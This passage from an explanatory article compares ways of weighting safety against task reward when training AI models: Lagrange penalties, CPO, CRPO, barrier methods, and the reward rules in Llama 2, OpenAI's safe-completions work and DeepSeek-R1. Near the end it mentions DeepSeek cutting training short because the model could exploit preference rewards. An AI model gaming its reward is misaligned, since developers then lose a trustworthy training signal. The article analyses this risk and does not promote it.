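Replacing the multiplier with the penalty raised safety by 6 percentage points under the old cost model and 18 under the new one. This is useful evidence for fixed penalties because the judges were human. But the prompts came from the researchers' own dataset, which they also used to train the new cost model, and they don't report how much they tuned the multiplier.

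With an exact penalty, the coefficient can't fall, but it can become too small as the reward grows. If the reward in the boldness example doubles, a κ of 2.5 lets harm rise to 0.16, while a κ of 10 holds harm at 0.04 until the reward quadruples. The developer can't see the safety margin, which is the ratio of κ to the multiplier, in the training log. The penalty also switches off as soon as the measured cost is below the limit, so a cost model that misses harm has an immediate effect.

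### Enforcing the limit at every update

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced CPO, which solves a small constrained problem at each step. It looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward whose predicted cost is within the limit and whose KL divergence from the current policy is at most δ. The KL limit defines a *trust region*, the neighbourhood in which the predictions are reasonably accurate. CPO calculates a new multiplier at each step, so slack from earlier steps doesn't accumulate in it.

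The predictions come from data that the current policy collected. According to *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), the predicted reward matches the true one in value and slope at the current policy. Further away, curvature introduces errors. Suppose the policy in the boldness example is at x = 0.1, where harm is 0.01 and rises at a rate of 0.2. A straight-line prediction allows x to rise to 0.25, where true harm is 0.0625. The next two steps bring x back to 0.205 and then almost exactly to 0.2. If the trust region limits each step to 0.05, x goes from 0.1 to 0.15 to 0.2 and never exceeds the limit.

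Achiam and colleagues bound the violation after any update by

√(2δ) γε/(1 − γ)²,

where γ is the discount factor and ε is the largest average amount, in any situation, by which the new policy's actions change the expected future cost. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the bound is 1,400, while a policy that incurs a cost of 1 at every step has a total discounted cost of only 100. They also derive an update that keeps the true cost within the limit every time, but its steps would be too small to be practical when γ is close to 1. CPO uses larger steps and accepts the weaker bound.

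When no policy in the trust region meets the limit, *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024), a later method of the same type, makes a recovery update that only reduces the cost. After every update, it also shortens the step if the new policy appears to break the limit. P3O's developers criticize such recovery updates for requiring extra interaction with the environment. They also note that CPO's calculations require a lot of computing for large networks and are awkward with several limits.

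Ray and colleagues, including Achiam, found in their Safety Gym benchmark that CPO exceeded the cost limit on nearly all the tasks, which they attributed to approximation errors. Simple Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO, an earlier trust-region algorithm, kept costs much closer to the limit, though they usually earned less reward. CPO's guarantee for each step therefore did not give it better control of the final cost.

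*CRPO* (Xu, Liang and Lan, 2021) uses a simpler rule. If every measured cost is within its limit plus a small tolerance, the next update increases the reward. Otherwise, it reduces one of the costs that are too high. In the boldness example with steps of 0.02 and no tolerance, a policy at x = 0.19 has a harm of 0.036, so it moves up to 0.21. Harm there is 0.044, so it moves back down, and it keeps alternating between the two values indefinitely.

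For policies stored as a table of probabilities, Xu and colleagues prove that the loss of reward and the violation both shrink in proportion to 1/√T after T updates. The guarantee covers a policy chosen at random from the steps at which the costs passed the test, so it doesn't cover the last policy. In the example, every policy that passes has x = 0.19, but the last policy may have x = 0.21.

CRPO has no multiplier that could drift, but it responds faster to a false reading than a multiplier would. If the measured cost wrongly drops below the limit, CRPO stops reducing harm at the next update, while a Lagrange multiplier still applies a penalty as it falls. A developer who raises CRPO's tolerance to make training smoother also raises the limit by the same amount.

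Interior-point Policy Optimization (2020) keeps the policy away from the cost limit d by adding a barrier term such as ln(d − C)/t to the reward, where C is the cost. A larger t makes the barrier weaker except very close to the limit. The term acts like a multiplier of 1/(t(d − C)). As C approaches d, the term goes to minus infinity and the multiplier grows without bound. The table shows the barrier's effect in the boldness example, including when the reward doubles.

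| t | Harm with reward x | Harm with reward 2x |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| 100 | 0.036 | 0.038 |
| 1,000 | 0.0396 | 0.0398 |

Harm stays under 0.04 in every case, even though the developer didn't adjust t when the reward doubled. No fixed weighted sum keeps harm that low in every case. The method loses some reward in exchange, and the loss is largest when t is small.

Barriers are hard to use on a model that starts out unsafe, as Alpaca-7B did, because the logarithm is undefined when the cost is above the limit. A developer would need another method to bring the cost down first. A large update can also push the cost past the limit. At t = 1,000 the remaining slack is only 0.0004, which ordinary measurement noise could easily exceed. The barrier strength needs monitoring because raising t allows more harm without changing the stated limit.

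### Rewards that depend on safety

Some developers make the task reward conditional on safety. Meta published one such rule in *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), its report on a family of open chat models. One reward model scored helpfulness and another scored safety, both from 0 to 1. Training used the safety score if the prompt came from a set designed to elicit unsafe answers or if the safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise it used the helpfulness score.

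For an ordinary prompt, a response with a helpfulness score of 0.9 and a safety score of 0.16 gets a reward of 0.9, but the same response with a safety score of 0.14 gets 0.14. Extra helpfulness can't make up for a safety score below the 0.15 threshold, but raising the safety score further above the threshold doesn't increase the reward on such prompts. Because the rule replaces one score with the other, it can also favour the wrong response. A flagged response with a safety score of 0.14 gets more than a safe but useless one with a helpfulness score of 0.10.

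On Meta's safety test set, the threshold flagged 55% of the unsafe responses, and 89% of the responses it flagged were unsafe. On an ordinary prompt, the other 45% of unsafe responses would have received their full helpfulness score. Always using the safety score on prompts Meta had identified as dangerous reduces this risk, but not for dangerous prompts that Meta missed.

OpenAI's researchers describe a multiplicative reward in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a method that OpenAI used for GPT-5. Earlier training taught models to decide whether to comply or refuse based on the user's apparent intent. The new method instead judges the answer itself, and rewards it by

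helpfulness × safety,

with both scores between 0 and 1. An answer with a safety score of zero earns nothing, however helpful it is. The model can still earn helpfulness for explaining a refusal or suggesting a safe alternative. OpenAI reports that this made models both safer, especially on questions with legitimate and harmful uses, and more helpful than training them to refuse. The failures that remained were also less severe.

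Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores avoids the drift in the doubled-reward example, because doubling either score doubles every response's total and leaves the ranking of responses unchanged. But the safety score cancels out helpfulness completely only when it is exactly zero. An answer with a helpfulness of 0.5 and a safety of 1 scores 0.5, while one with 0.9 and 0.6 scores 0.54, so training favours the less safe answer. Adding 1 to every helpfulness score reverses the ranking, because the totals become 1.5 and 1.14. The graders' scales, rather than a coefficient, therefore set the trade-off between helpfulness and safety.

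Like the all-or-nothing driving reward, a gate can leave training without a signal when every response to a prompt scores zero. A gate also means that drift can occur through the classifier and its threshold instead of through a coefficient. If the classifier becomes less accurate on the trained model's responses, harmful answers start to earn the full task reward without any change in the logged coefficients.

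### What AI companies disclose

Few companies publish enough detail to show how much their safety rewards count. *Llama 2* is unusually complete and gives the formula, the threshold and its error rates. OpenAI's 2025 paper gives the formula for combining the scores, but outsiders can't run its graders or see how their scores changed during GPT-5's training. Anthropic's 2025 system cards for its Claude models name the training methods, such as human feedback and a written set of principles, but don't give a formula for the reward.

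DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, described its reward in more detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It sorted general prompts into a helpfulness set and a safety set and scored each set with a different reward model, so no coefficient balanced the two scores on a single prompt. The balance between helpfulness and safety instead depends largely on the share of safety prompts in the training mix. Cutting that share from 20% to 10% would roughly halve the safety training in each update without changing the reward formula. DeepSeek also added general prompts and preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training with those rewards could lead the model to exploit them.

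To check for drift, an outside reviewer would need four things that these documents don't provide together: the share of safety prompts over time, the thresholds and any changes to them, how often the gate was triggered, and the safety graders' accuracy on responses from the final model. A published formula lets the reviewer rule out some problems. For example, OpenAI's paper shows that doubling the helpfulness score would not weaken the safety term, but it doesn't show whether a partly harmful answer gets a safety score of 0.6 or 0.1.
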